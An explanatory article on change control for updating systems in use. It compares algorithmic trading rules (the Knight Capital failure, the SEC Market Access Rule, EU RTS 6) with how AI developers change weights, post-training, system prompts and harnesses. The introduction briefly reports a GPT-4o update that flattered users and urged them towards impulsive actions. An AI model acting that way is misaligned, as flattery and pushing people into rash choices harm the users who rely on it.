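# Change control for updating deployed AI models, with lessons from algorithmic trading rules

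## How trading firms and AI developers change systems in use

Change control is the procedure an organisation follows to propose, review, test, approve, release, record and, if necessary, reverse a change to a system in use. In algorithmic trading, where computers decide the timing, price and quantity of trades, regulators have written much of that procedure into law, often after costly accidents. The companies behind AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude also change their systems often, but mostly follow their own procedures.

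Trading firms and AI developers both change systems that act many times a second while customers are relying on them. If testing misses a fault, the system may repeat it thousands of times before anyone notices. Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software deployment. In its order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) observed that the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, three days after finishing its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it did so because the new version flattered users and urged them towards impulsive actions.

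### The path of an order

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy a large block of one company's shares. Beason and Wahal (2020) describe the usual process in *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms*. A portfolio manager enters the order into an order management system, which tracks the fund's holdings and cash and checks the order against internal rules and the law. The system may combine it with orders for the same stock from the fund's other managers. The order then moves to an execution management system, where the fund's traders watch the market and choose a broker and one of the broker's algorithms. The algorithm splits the order the broker receives, called the parent order, into many smaller child orders and sends them to trading venues, which are exchanges and similar markets that match buyers with sellers. Reports of each completed trade return to the fund through the same chain.

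Some clients run their own algorithms and use the broker only for its membership of the trading venue. EU rules call this direct electronic access.

Brokers split a large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders because a large order reveals the trader's intentions. In the data that Beason and Wahal studied, from a large American broker between 2012 and 2016, even a child order that was only waiting in the queue moved quoted prices by 0.84 basis points (hundredths of a percent) within ten seconds. The average parent order was for $287,000 of stock and took 84 minutes. The 2.3 million parent orders produced more than 300 million child orders, about 130 each, which nobody at the fund or the broker reviews individually.

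A program called a router chooses where to send each child order. According to the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), a proposal to loosen the rules on routing, 17 exchanges now trade listed stocks in the United States, and more than half of all volume regularly trades off exchanges. At Knight, orders passed through a customer interface, an order management system and a system for filling orders in-house before reaching the router, the last piece of Knight's own software before the market. The router turned parent orders into child orders and sent them out.

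### Code and settings

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market regulators, counts a computerised set of rules as a trading algorithm if those rules set at least one feature of an order by themselves, such as the timing, price or quantity. This definition appears in ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a non-binding guide for national supervisors. It excludes a simple router that only chooses the venue but includes a "smart" router that also slices the order or adjusts its price.

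Barclays' *FAQs* (2026) describe software with three parts for clients who trade American shares. A scheduler decides how much to trade in each period, using the client's instructions and a forecast of market volume. An order-placement component turns that amount into order quantities and prices, using a model that predicts short-term price movements. A router then selects the trading venues.

All of that is code written by the bank. The client controls a handful of parameters, which are settings the code reads when it starts work. Those in Beason and Wahal's data include a limit price beyond which the client will not trade, a start and an end time, and a maximum share of the market's volume. The same code behaves very differently when a client raises the maximum share from 5% to 30%. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Rule 606 of Regulation NMS* list "adjusting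 or customizing algorithm parameters" and choosing the algorithm as separate acts of judgement that a broker must account for to its customer under American disclosure rules.

Barclays' platform may handle a client's order differently from one day to the next, either because somebody changed a setting or because Barclays changed the platform itself, which it reserves the right to do "at any time". Barclays may also run experiments in which only some live orders get a new feature.

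### The layers of an AI service

A deployed AI service has more places to make a change, and they are harder to tell apart from outside.

The bottom layer is the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A developer changes them all at once by releasing a new model. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 to succeed Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* acknowledges that the new model did better on hard problems and wrote at greater length.

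Post-training is the further training that turns a raw base model into a usable assistant. OpenAI says it first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. It then has the model answer prompts, rates the answers with reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and user approval, and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. Post-training changes the model's weights rather than adding a separate component to the running service, and a developer can repeat it without training a new model from scratch. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, each with fresh post-training and all under the same product name. A typical adjustment is a new reward signal, such as one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

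The layer above the model is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary prose that the developer puts before every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts*, a public page of the company's documentation, explains that the prompt in the Claude apps supplies up-to-date information, such as which models and products Anthropic offers, and encourages certain habits, such as discussing topics factually. A product launch is reason enough to edit the prompt. These edits do not reach customers who build their own software on Claude through its programming interface (the API), so the same model can behave differently in the apps and in that software.

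The harness is the software around the model that supplies prompts, memory, tools and settings. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic changed one such setting in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. It lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, from "high" to "medium", to cut delays so long that the screen seemed frozen. Users complained that the tool had become less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on April 7. The setting is similar to a trading parameter because the product sends one value with each request and the model does not change.

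The last layer is the serving hardware. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chip, made by Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and says that each "requires specific optimizations", in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Retuning the software for one of these chips is routine, and ideally users don't notice, but sometimes they do. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), three separate faults in this layer intermittently worsened Claude's answers in late summer 2025.

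Developers can often make the same change at more than one layer. Anthropic used training, prompting and product design to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. The choice of layer affects who experiences the change. New weights affect every product that uses the model, whereas a line in the Claude Code prompt affects only Claude Code but can apply to several models at once. A user who notices worse answers sees only the combined result and cannot tell which layer changed.

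### The steps of change control

Firms group and name the steps differently, but the usual order is proposal, review, testing, approval, staged rollout, monitoring and rollback.

A proposal sets out what will change, and somebody then decides how much scrutiny it deserves. In trading that decision turns on whether the change is material, which for ESMA means that it may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance with the rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) looked at how ten firms that trade with their own money handle this, and in the 

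The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reported that most of the firms it covered had a written definition of a material change. Some also checked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. At OpenAI, staff begin an update by testing small adjustments to training one at a time, then combine them into a single candidate model.

In review, people other than the author examine the change. For software, this means reading the code. At some of the FCA's firms, compliance staff also questioned developers about how an algorithm would behave in the market. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is to have experienced model designers talk with the new model, in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks".

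A trading firm runs a conformance test to confirm that its algorithm interacts correctly with a venue's systems. It also runs simulations to see how the algorithm performs in a stressed market, using either invented conditions or a replay of a difficult day from the past. AI developers rely on evaluations, which are fixed sets of tasks or questions with a method of scoring the answers. OpenAI's evaluations cover mathematics, coding, conversation and safety.

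Approval identifies who decided to make a change. ESMA expects firms to timestamp, approve and record every material change, and some firms in the FCA's sample required a senior manager to sign off every change, however small.

Trading firms and AI developers then usually release a change in stages, so that any fault at first affects few people or puts little money at risk. The FCA found firms sending small pilot trades into the live market and studying the results closely before going further. OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the existing version, a method known as A/B testing.

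Monitoring continues after everyone has the new version, and if it reveals a serious enough problem, the firm rolls back to the old one. The time this takes depends on the layer being changed. OpenAI could edit GPT-4o's system prompt in a night, but needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier model without destabilising the service. A rollback also doesn't undo what the faulty version has already done, so a trading firm still owns the shares it bought by mistake.

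### Reading a change and measuring one

An engineer can read conventional code line by line and see what a change does. For example, an order router might have an instruction to stop sending child orders once it has bought all the shares in the parent order. If a programmer deletes that instruction, a colleague who reads the edit can see, before the router sends any orders, that it may never stop sending them.

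Retraining changes a great many weights at once, and none is labeled with a behavior such as "flatter the user", so a reviewer can't read the change as they could an edited line of code. To learn what the training did, the developer has to give the new model tasks, score its answers and compare them with the old model's. This comparison can only reveal changes in behavior that the tasks test. OpenAI acknowledges this limit: "Our evals won't catch everything."

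Two faults in Claude Code from the spring of 2026 show the difference. One was a programming error. Anthropic meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the code cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. The mistake was in the program's text, and Opus 4.7 found it when Anthropic later gave it the relevant code and asked it to review the change.

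The other was a sentence in the system prompt that told the model to keep its messages short. Nothing in the sentence suggested that it would make Claude write worse code. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, saw no decline and released it. Staff later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. A system prompt is therefore an intermediate case, because people can read it but can't tell its effect from the wording.

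Readable code is not necessarily safe. The memory bug had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and Opus 4.6 missed it when given the same review task as its successor. But inspection can reveal a fault before release without anyone having to guess in advance which behaviour to measure.

Trading systems and AI models overlap. Barclays' scheduler depends on a volume forecast, and some trading firms use machine learning. ESMA therefore includes retraining among the changes after which a firm should consider testing an algorithm again. It also warns that a series of small recalibrations, each too minor to trigger a test, can add up to an untested material change.

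## Knight Capital, 2012: a faulty deployment and a harmful rollback

Knight Capital's failure also involved a small change that nobody tested. In 2005 the firm moved one function in its order router. The move did no harm until August 1, 2012, when an incomplete software installation brought some old code back into use. Over about 45 minutes that morning, Knight traded more than 397 million shares by mistake. Its trading for customers and for itself made up about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The most detailed official account is the SEC's October 2013 settlement order, whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

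### Old code in the router

Knight's router, SMARS, once included a function named Power Peg. As Power Peg filled a parent order, a counter added up the shares traded. When the total reached the size of the parent order, the counter stopped the code from sending more child orders.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers, where an incoming order could still start it. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence of steps so that another application could use it. The move disabled the counter within Power Peg, which, if started, would keep sending child orders after it had filled the parent order. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move, and the fault first cost the firm money in 2012. The SEC concluded that a written rule requiring a retest could have exposed the fault before then.

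Dormant code is code that nobody uses but that can still run. It is hazardous because a change elsewhere can break it without anyone noticing. When a function in daily use breaks, customers or staff soon complain, but Power Peg stayed broken for seven years without producing a bad order.

On July 3, 2012, the SEC approved the New York Stock Exchange's Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme for small investors' orders that was due to start on August 1. Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part, and intended this code to replace the old Power Peg function. The router chose between functions by reading a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, and Knight reused Power Peg's flag for the new function. A "yes" would start the new function on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server that still had the old code.

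SMARS ran on eight servers. Starting July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers a day, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work. Knight had no written procedures for deploying code to SMARS, although other groups in the firm had them for their own systems.

Knight rolled out the code in stages, but this did not expose the missed server. The exchange's program had not begun, so presumably no live order carried the flag, and the server the technician had missed behaved like the other seven. Knight at first described the timing differently. In a quarterly filing of August 9, quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), the firm connected the losses with "the installation that day of trading software". The SEC's chronology came a year later, after an investigation, and is probably more reliable.

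### Forty-five minutes of trading

When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth read the flag and started Power Peg. For an order to buy 100 shares, for example, the server sent out a child order and a trading venue filled it. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent order was complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS. Without a working counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders in rapid succession.

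Power Peg processed only 212 parent orders, but they led to more than 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks. That is about 19,000 executions per parent order, compared with about 130 child orders per parent order in Beason and Wahal's data. By the time Knight stopped the router, the firm held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It also had a short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

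Some of the loss came from the trades themselves. At any moment, a buyer in a hurry pays slightly more for a share than a seller in a hurry receives, a difference called the spread. According to The Register (2012), Knight's software repeatedly bought at the higher price and sold at the lower one. In the shares of Exelon, an electricity company, it made as many as 40 trades a second and lost 15 cents a share each time it bought and sold. International Business Times reported a similar early analysis by an outside data firm, Nanex. The spread cannot explain the whole loss, because Knight also ended the morning with billions of dollars of shares that it had bought and not sold, or sold and not bought back.

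Knight had to unwind those positions at a loss, partly because its own orders had moved prices. In 75 of the stocks, it accounted for more than a fifth of the trading volume, and the price moved by more than 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half the volume, and the price moved by more than 10%. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reported that shares in Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14. Other investors who traded these stocks that morning got better or worse prices than they would have otherwise.

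Knight first estimated the loss at $440 million, or about $10 million a minute according to Popper (2012) in the *New York Times*. The firm later raised the figure to $461.1 million, including related costs. Customers and trading partners lost confidence in the firm. Knight Capital (2012) acknowledged that the crisis would have threatened its ability to operate if investors had not supplied $400 million within days. Knight merged with another trading firm, GETCO, in July 2013.

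The faulty router also caused Knight to break short-selling rules. Many of the unintended orders were short sales, which a broker must label. The broker must also borrow the shares first, or have good reason to think it can. Knight neither labeled these orders nor met the borrowing requirement. It paid a $12 million penalty for all of its violations, less than 3% of what it had lost in the market.

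### Missed warnings and missing stops

Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened. Some of the orders eligible for the new program were for pre-market trading, and SMARS began processing them early that morning. Between about 8:01 and 9:30 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the recipients generally did not read them. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the open.

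John Allspaw, an engineer who works on large websites, warned against reading too much into the number of e-mails. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), he pointed out that engineers routinely get automatic messages they have learned to treat as noise. He wanted to know whether Knight's system had sent these e-mails before, and whether the recipients trusted them. The SEC's order contains neither answer, but the SEC wanted Knight to have a procedure that fed such messages into its system monitoring, a remedy that did not depend on staff reading their e-mail more carefully.

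Once trading began, senior staff saw that something was wrong. Power Peg's surplus trades piled up in the 33 Account, where Knight held trades that its systems could not match to an unfilled parent order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's gross position, which is the value of everything bought plus everything sold short. But it had not connected the limit to any automatic control that could block orders.

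The staff were watching a screen called PMON, which showed positions only after trades had happened. PMON raised no alerts and did not display account limits, so staff had to know each account's limit to see that Knight had exceeded it. During heavy trading, including on August 1, it fell behind and showed inaccurate figures. The 33 Account also collected positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly work out where these had come from. Officials on the exchange's trading floor may also have noticed the unusual trades and told Knight that it was the source. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's website, reports this, but the SEC's order does not mention it.

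Knight had few automatic stops to compensate for its staff's slow response. It did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it, a check that would have shown thousands of child orders for a parent order that was already complete. Its price cap kept orders within 9.5% of the best market price at the time SMARS received the parent order, but the cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, as all 212 parent orders did. Some trading groups had position limits, but these did not count unfilled orders. One trading group already had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a set limit on profit and loss, but Knight had not built a similar stop for SMARS.

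Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, offer an explanation for why the monitoring screen helped so little. They draw on interviews with market participants, fieldwork at a trading firm, and a theory of accidents that the sociologist Charles Perrow developed from the near-meltdown at Three Mile Island. Perrow called a system tightly coupled when the output of one part goes straight into the next with little slack, so people have hardly any time to step in. Automated markets are tightly coupled. Knight was relying on people to notice a number, remember the limit, find the cause and act, while the router made nearly 1,500 trades a second.

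### Why the rollback made things worse

Knight had no written procedure for an incident like this. It left the problem mainly to its technology team, who searched for the cause while SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly.

The decision was understandable, because the trouble had started on the first morning of a new program and people usually suspect the newest change first. Allspaw found it unsurprising that the team tried returning to the last working version, and asked which signals had led them to think it would help. But on those seven servers, the new code had kept flagged orders from starting Power Peg. Removing it left the servers with the old code while customers' orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes", so those servers began to start Power Peg too.

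The old code had done no harm in July because no order carried the flag that activated it. By August 1 some orders did, so the old code had become dangerous although nobody had edited it. Knight's rollback reversed the change to its software but not the change to its incoming orders. To restore July's conditions, Knight would also have had to refuse the flagged orders or clear the flag before they reached SMARS. If Knight spread its orders evenly over the eight servers, the rollback raised the share of new flagged orders that reached Power Peg from one in eight to all.

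A team planning a rollback therefore has to check whether the earlier version can handle the system's current inputs. Knight could have checked by sending one flagged order to the old code on a test server. It had never done so, because it had only just given the flag a new meaning.

Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the losses from growing, whatever was causing them. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to do this. Allspaw doubted that a document could have helped much, because diagnosing a fault under pressure takes practice and improvisation. Diagnosis does take both, but staff can disconnect a router before diagnosing the fault, provided they already have the authority. SMARS handled at least 1% of all trading in listed American shares, so an engineer without instructions might well hesitate to cut off that many customers on a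 suspicion.

### How soon a limit would have acted

A rough calculation shows how much an automatic block could have saved. Knight's long and short positions together came to $6.65 billion. Spread evenly over 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds, that is:

$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second

At that rate the 33 Account would have passed its $2 million limit in about 0.8 seconds. If Knight had enforced the limit with a hard block, which a trader cannot override, SMARS would have stopped within about a second of the first bad orders.

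The even rate is a simplification, because the position probably grew faster after the rollback, when more servers were running Power Peg. The $6.65 billion also leaves out shares that Knight bought and then sold during the 45 minutes. Even if the position had at first grown at only a tenth of the average rate, the limit would still have acted in about eight seconds.

Knight lost about 6.9% of the value of its final gross position. The table applies the same percentage to earlier stopping points.

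| Trading stops after | Gross position | Loss at 6.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $0.14 million |
| 41 seconds | $100 million | $7 million |
| 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The first three losses are probably too high, since smaller positions would have moved prices less. The $100 million row is an invented example of a firm-wide limit, which would have to be much higher than the limit for one holding account. The five-minute row shows what Knight might have lost if a person had seen the positions on the screen and promptly disconnected the router.

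A low limit also has drawbacks. The 33 Account took in unmatched trades from several sources, so an unusually busy but harmless morning might have triggered a block set at $2 million and left customers' orders unfilled. Min and Borch add that precautions that protect one firm can sometimes make the market as a whole less stable. In the brief crash of May 6, 2010, many firms quickly withdrew from trading, and prices fell further.

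American regulators let each firm choose its own threshold. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) calls the choice a matter of "reasonable business judgment" and says a broker should be ready to show why it picked a particular threshold, how that threshold meaningfully limits its exposure and how it checks that the threshold is still suitable.

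### The Market Access Rule

The SEC already had a rule against accidents of this kind. It adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, gives the hypothetical example of a faulty algorithm that sends an order for 300 shares at $20 a thousand times a second. If the firm took two minutes to notice, the algorithm would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC wanted brokers to block such orders before they reached an exchange.

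The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), covers any broker with direct access to a trading venue. The broker must maintain and document controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. These controls must include a capital threshold, which caps the broker's total exposure, and must automatically reject any order that would exceed it. Knight violated this requirement because it had no such threshold for the whole firm. It relied on PMON, which could not reject orders.

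The rule also requires brokers to reject clearly mistaken orders, meaning those outside suitable limits on price or size, taken singly or over a short period, and those that look like duplicates. In its order against Knight, the SEC decided that the firm should have had such controls "immediately prior to the submission of orders to the market", a phrase that does not appear in the rule. Knight checked for erroneous orders at several earlier points in its system, but those checks could not catch the bad orders because the 212 parent orders were genuine customer requests and SMARS created the bad orders afterwards.

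At least once a year, a broker has to review how well its controls work. Knight's compliance department had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they functioned as intended, but it did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Staff disagreed about whether some later reviews required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed. The written description of the controls was so incomplete that reviewers had to spend considerable time correcting it before they could assess anything. Knight did not add its Lead Market Making desk, which had recently made several erroneous trades, to the description until July 2012.

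The chief executive must then certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" in place to comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting error he had not noticed and that he believed he was certifying compliance. It still found a violation, because a firm can have processes that do not work.

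The SEC based its findings about deployment checks, second technicians and dormant code on the broker's general duty to manage "financial, regulatory, and other risks". The rule's text mentions none of these specifics. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013), so brokers had no earlier SEC decision to consult. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note by the law firm WilmerHale, remarked that several of the findings resembled Regulation SCI, a separate set of requirements for testing and maintaining critical systems. At that time the SEC had only proposed Regulation SCI, and the proposal did not cover brokers in general. European rules are more explicit about how trading firms must record and approve software changes.

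Allspaw objected that words such as "appropriate" and "reasonably designed" are defined by the outcome. Knight's controls were the same on July 31 as on August 1, so by this standard they were adequate until the day they failed. A commenter, JC, replied that the rule had called for limits at the point of entry to the market well before the accident, and that an order router needs independent limits because good software practices and reviews will not catch everything. Allspaw's objection is strong against the findings on deployment, which a broker could hardly have predicted from the rule's text. It is much weaker against the finding on capital thresholds, because the rule required a system that rejected orders and Knight did not have one on either day.

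The rule remains in force. FINRA, which supervises American brokers under the SEC, still devotes a section of its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) to the rule.

### Narrow responses to earlier errors

Knight had made a similar mistake ten months earlier. One weekend in October 2011, it used test data in a disaster recovery exercise. On Monday morning, its Lead Market Making desk, which continuously offered to buy and sell certain shares, was still using the test data to generate its prices. The error cost Knight nearly $7.5 million.

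Knight made three changes in response, all concerning the system that had failed. It restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist. According to the SEC, Knight did not consider more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders from any of its systems, whatever the cause. The agency criticised the firm for limiting itself to changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring".

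Allspaw regarded this part of the order as typical hindsight, since anyone who knows how a story ended can pick out earlier events that seem to point to it. But the SEC's criticism does not depend on Knight having foreseen the Power Peg failure. After October 2011 the firm knew that one of its automated systems could trade on bad information until somebody noticed, and it could have asked which of its other systems could do the same. Organisations with good safety records in dangerous work, such as air traffic control, habitually ask questions like this. Min and Borch write that such organisations take a close interest in small failures and are reluctant to accept simple explanations of them.

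The settlement required Knight to pay for a broader review by an independent consultant. The review covered the development of all the firm's critical software, the deployment of new code, the order routers, the link between capital thresholds and order entry, and incident response procedures. Knight had to adopt the consultant's recommendations or agree on alternatives, and the consultant then had to check how the firm was applying them.

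## European rules for changing a trading algorithm

Supervisors in the European Union can check a firm against a list of specific steps, whereas the SEC had to judge Knight's code deployment under a broker's general duty to manage risk. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, sets out these steps and adds detail to MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. Articles 5 to 11 cover the testing, approval and release of trading software. Later articles cover automatic limits on live orders and "kill functionality", the means of cancelling all live orders at once.

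Suppose a firm in Amsterdam has an algorithm that keeps buy and sell orders waiting on an exchange and updates their prices once a second. A programmer proposes updating them every time the market price moves.

### From proposal to release

Before the firm makes a substantial update, Article 5 requires it to have a clearly defined method for developing and testing its algorithms. The method has to cover design, performance, record-keeping and approval, assign responsibilities, and give staff a way to seek instructions. The method must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and complies with the regulation and each trading venue's rules. The algorithm must also keep working in a stressed market without adding to the disorder, and the firm must be able to switch it off.

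No test can guarantee that software will never behave in an unintended manner. This part of Article 5 is therefore open to John Allspaw's complaint about the American rule, that a firm learns it has fallen short only when something goes wrong. Most of the other steps are easier to enforce because an inspector can check at any time whether the firm has taken them.

The programmer first tries the new version in a test environment, where the firm can replay a day of falling prices to see whether the faster algorithm keeps selling at lower and lower prices. Article 7 requires the firm to keep this environment separate from its production environment, which covers the traders' software and hardware, order routing, market data, databases, risk controls and post-trade systems. The firm may build its own test environment or use one from a trading venue, a vendor or the broker that gives it market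 access, but it stays responsible for the testing.

Article 6 adds a conformance test, which must cover the exchange's matching of orders and the data it sends back. The Amsterdam firm must run the test before any material update and whenever the exchange materially changes its own systems. The test covers only the "basic elements" of the algorithm. Knight's Power Peg code might well have passed, since trading venues accepted and filled its surplus orders.

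Article 11 then requires a review by someone senior management has designated, and the depth of the review must be proportionate to the size of the change. Under Article 5, a designated person must also authorise the release. Neither article expressly bars programmers from reviewing their own work, although the firm must separate the duties of trading desks and supporting functions. The firm must also tell the traders in charge of the algorithm, compliance staff and risk managers about any change in what its systems do.

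Article 8 requires the firm to set limits before deployment on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it uses. The Amsterdam firm might begin with five stocks on one exchange, no order above €20,000 and no position above €200,000. Article 8 contains no figures and no timetable for raising the limits, so a firm could comply with limits far too high to be useful. Where the firm applies the limits also matters. At Knight, the server that failed was running the old code, so a limit on all orders leaving the router would have caught the fault, but a limit attached only to the new code would have missed it.

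Finally, Article 5 requires the firm to keep records showing who made each material change, who approved it, what it was and when it was made. If the algorithm malfunctions a week later, staff can quickly list what has changed. Knight's staff would have found the July deployment in such records, but not necessarily the missed server. A single entry for all eight servers would have described the installation that Knight intended, and Article 5 does not require the firm to check each machine against the record.

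### The yearly checks

Under Article 9, the firm must assess its algorithms, approval procedures, business continuity plans and overall compliance every year. The risk management function writes a validation report with help from technical staff. Internal auditors, if the firm has any, audit the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must correct any deficiencies described in the report.

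The yearly assessment includes the stress tests in Article 10. The firm must test its systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume it handled in the previous six months. ESMA accepts that doubled trading volume is harder to simulate, because a trade passes through the whole chain from order creation to post-trade processing. For this test, it expects "a reasonable level of assurance".

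These tests measure capacity, and firms run them on a yearly schedule. Updating prices at every market move might triple the firm's messages to 120 million on a busy day, well beyond the 80 million it has tested. Article 10 would not require another stress test until the next assessment, so the firm has to catch the problem in the tests it runs before release under Article 5.

### What counts as a material change

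Several of these duties depend on how large the change is. The regulation uses the terms "substantial update", "material update" and "material change", but Articles 5 to 11 define none of them. ESMA tried to clarify the terms in its supervisory briefing of February 26, 2026, which defines both a material change and a substantial update as a modification that "may alter" the behavior, risk or regulatory compliance of an algorithm, trading system or strategy. The briefing also lists types of change after which a firm should consider testing again.

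| Type of change | ESMA's examples |
|---|---|
| Logic or decision rules | A new way of determining price, timing or quantity |
| Execution behaviour | Different order types, order slicing or routing |
| Scope | Use in new instruments, venues or asset classes |
| Risk controls | New thresholds, kill switch logic or alert triggers |
| External dependencies | A new outside provider or data feed, or changes to trading systems or access arrangements |
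| Adaptive capabilities | Retraining or modifying machine-learning components |

The Amsterdam firm's proposal belongs in the first row because it alters when the algorithm changes its prices. Later extending the new version from one exchange to three would be a change of scope, even if the code stayed the same. Raising the algorithm's limits is a change to risk controls. ESMA also requires firms to test pre-trade controls, the automatic checks on orders, before first using them, and considers it good practice to retest them after each recalibration.

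The words "may alter" make the definition broad. When Knight moved Power Peg's counter in 2005, an engineer could have believed that Power Peg would behave as before. Under ESMA's wording, that belief would not have justified skipping a test, because moving a counter that stops orders could affect those orders.

ESMA states that the rules require testing after each material change, but it introduces the list as "good practice" and asks firms only to "consider" retesting. A firm could read this as permission to decide, case by case, whether a change on the list needs a new test.

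### A component retrained every week

Machine learning makes the definition harder to apply because a firm may retrain a component on a regular schedule. This may not be common in trading yet. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found only limited use of AI in autonomous trading and execution, as reported in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026).

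Suppose a firm's trading algorithm prices its orders automatically, using a model that predicts a share's price a few seconds ahead. The firm retrains the model every weekend on recent data but leaves the surrounding code and settings unchanged. Because of this automatic pricing, the rules on algorithmic trading apply. They would not apply if the prediction only appeared on a screen for a trader who placed orders by hand.

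Read literally, ESMA's definition makes every retraining a material change, because the firm retrains the component to change its predictions, which affect the orders. But ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change, which implies that some are too minor to count by themselves. A firm could therefore defend a lighter weekly routine if it can show that the algorithm still behaves much as it did when last fully tested.

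| Step | If every retraining is material | If small retrainings are routine |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in a separate environment (Articles 5 and 7) | Full set every week | Short comparison every week, full set when changes add up |
| Conformance test (Article 6) | Every week | When changes add up |
| Preset limits (Article 8) | Confirmed every week | Stay in force |
| Review and authorisation (Articles 5 and 11) | Every week | When changes add up |
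| Change record (Article 5) | Every week | Required when changes add up, but needed weekly to measure them |
| Self-assessment and stress tests (Articles 9 and 10) | Every year | Every year |

The stricter reading fits ESMA's words better, and it may require less work than it seems. A firm can automate most of the weekly tests, and Article 11 allows a shorter review for a smaller change. The conformance test is unlikely to find a problem, because retraining does not alter the format of the orders or how the algorithm reads the exchange's data. Simulations are much more likely to find one.

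Under either reading the firm needs to know how far the algorithm has moved. ESMA does not prescribe a measure. One approach is to keep a copy of the last fully tested version, and to run it and each new version through the same replayed market days. The firm can then compare their behaviour, for instance the largest position that each builds up when prices fall sharply:

change in week *n* = (*P*ₙ − *P*₀) ÷ *P*₀

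Here *P*ₙ is the largest position of the version trained in week *n*, and *P*₀ is the largest position of the last fully tested version. Suppose *P*₀ is 10,000 shares, each retraining raises the largest position by 3%, and the firm runs its full tests whenever the change exceeds 10%.

| Week | Largest position (shares) | Change from previous week | Change from last fully tested version |
|---|---|---|---|
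| 1 | 10,300 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 10,609 | 3% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 10,927 | 3% | 9.3% |
| 4 | 11,255 | 3% | 12.6% |
| 26 | 21,566 | 3% | 115.7% |

If the firm compares each version only with its predecessor, it sees a change of 3% every week and never runs the full tests. After half a year, the algorithm's positions are more than twice as large as those of the last fully tested version. If the firm compares each version with that one instead, it stops the week 4 version before release. If the week 4 version then passes the full tests, it becomes the new reference. If it fails, the firm can keep using the week 3 version while it looks for the cause.

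Each version that passes becomes the reference for the next, so the algorithm can still change a great deal over a year through small, tested steps. The position limit that the firm set under Article 8 stays fixed unless somebody changes it. With no other check, a limit of 15,000 shares would not restrain the algorithm until week 14, and then only on a live trading day as bad as the replayed one.

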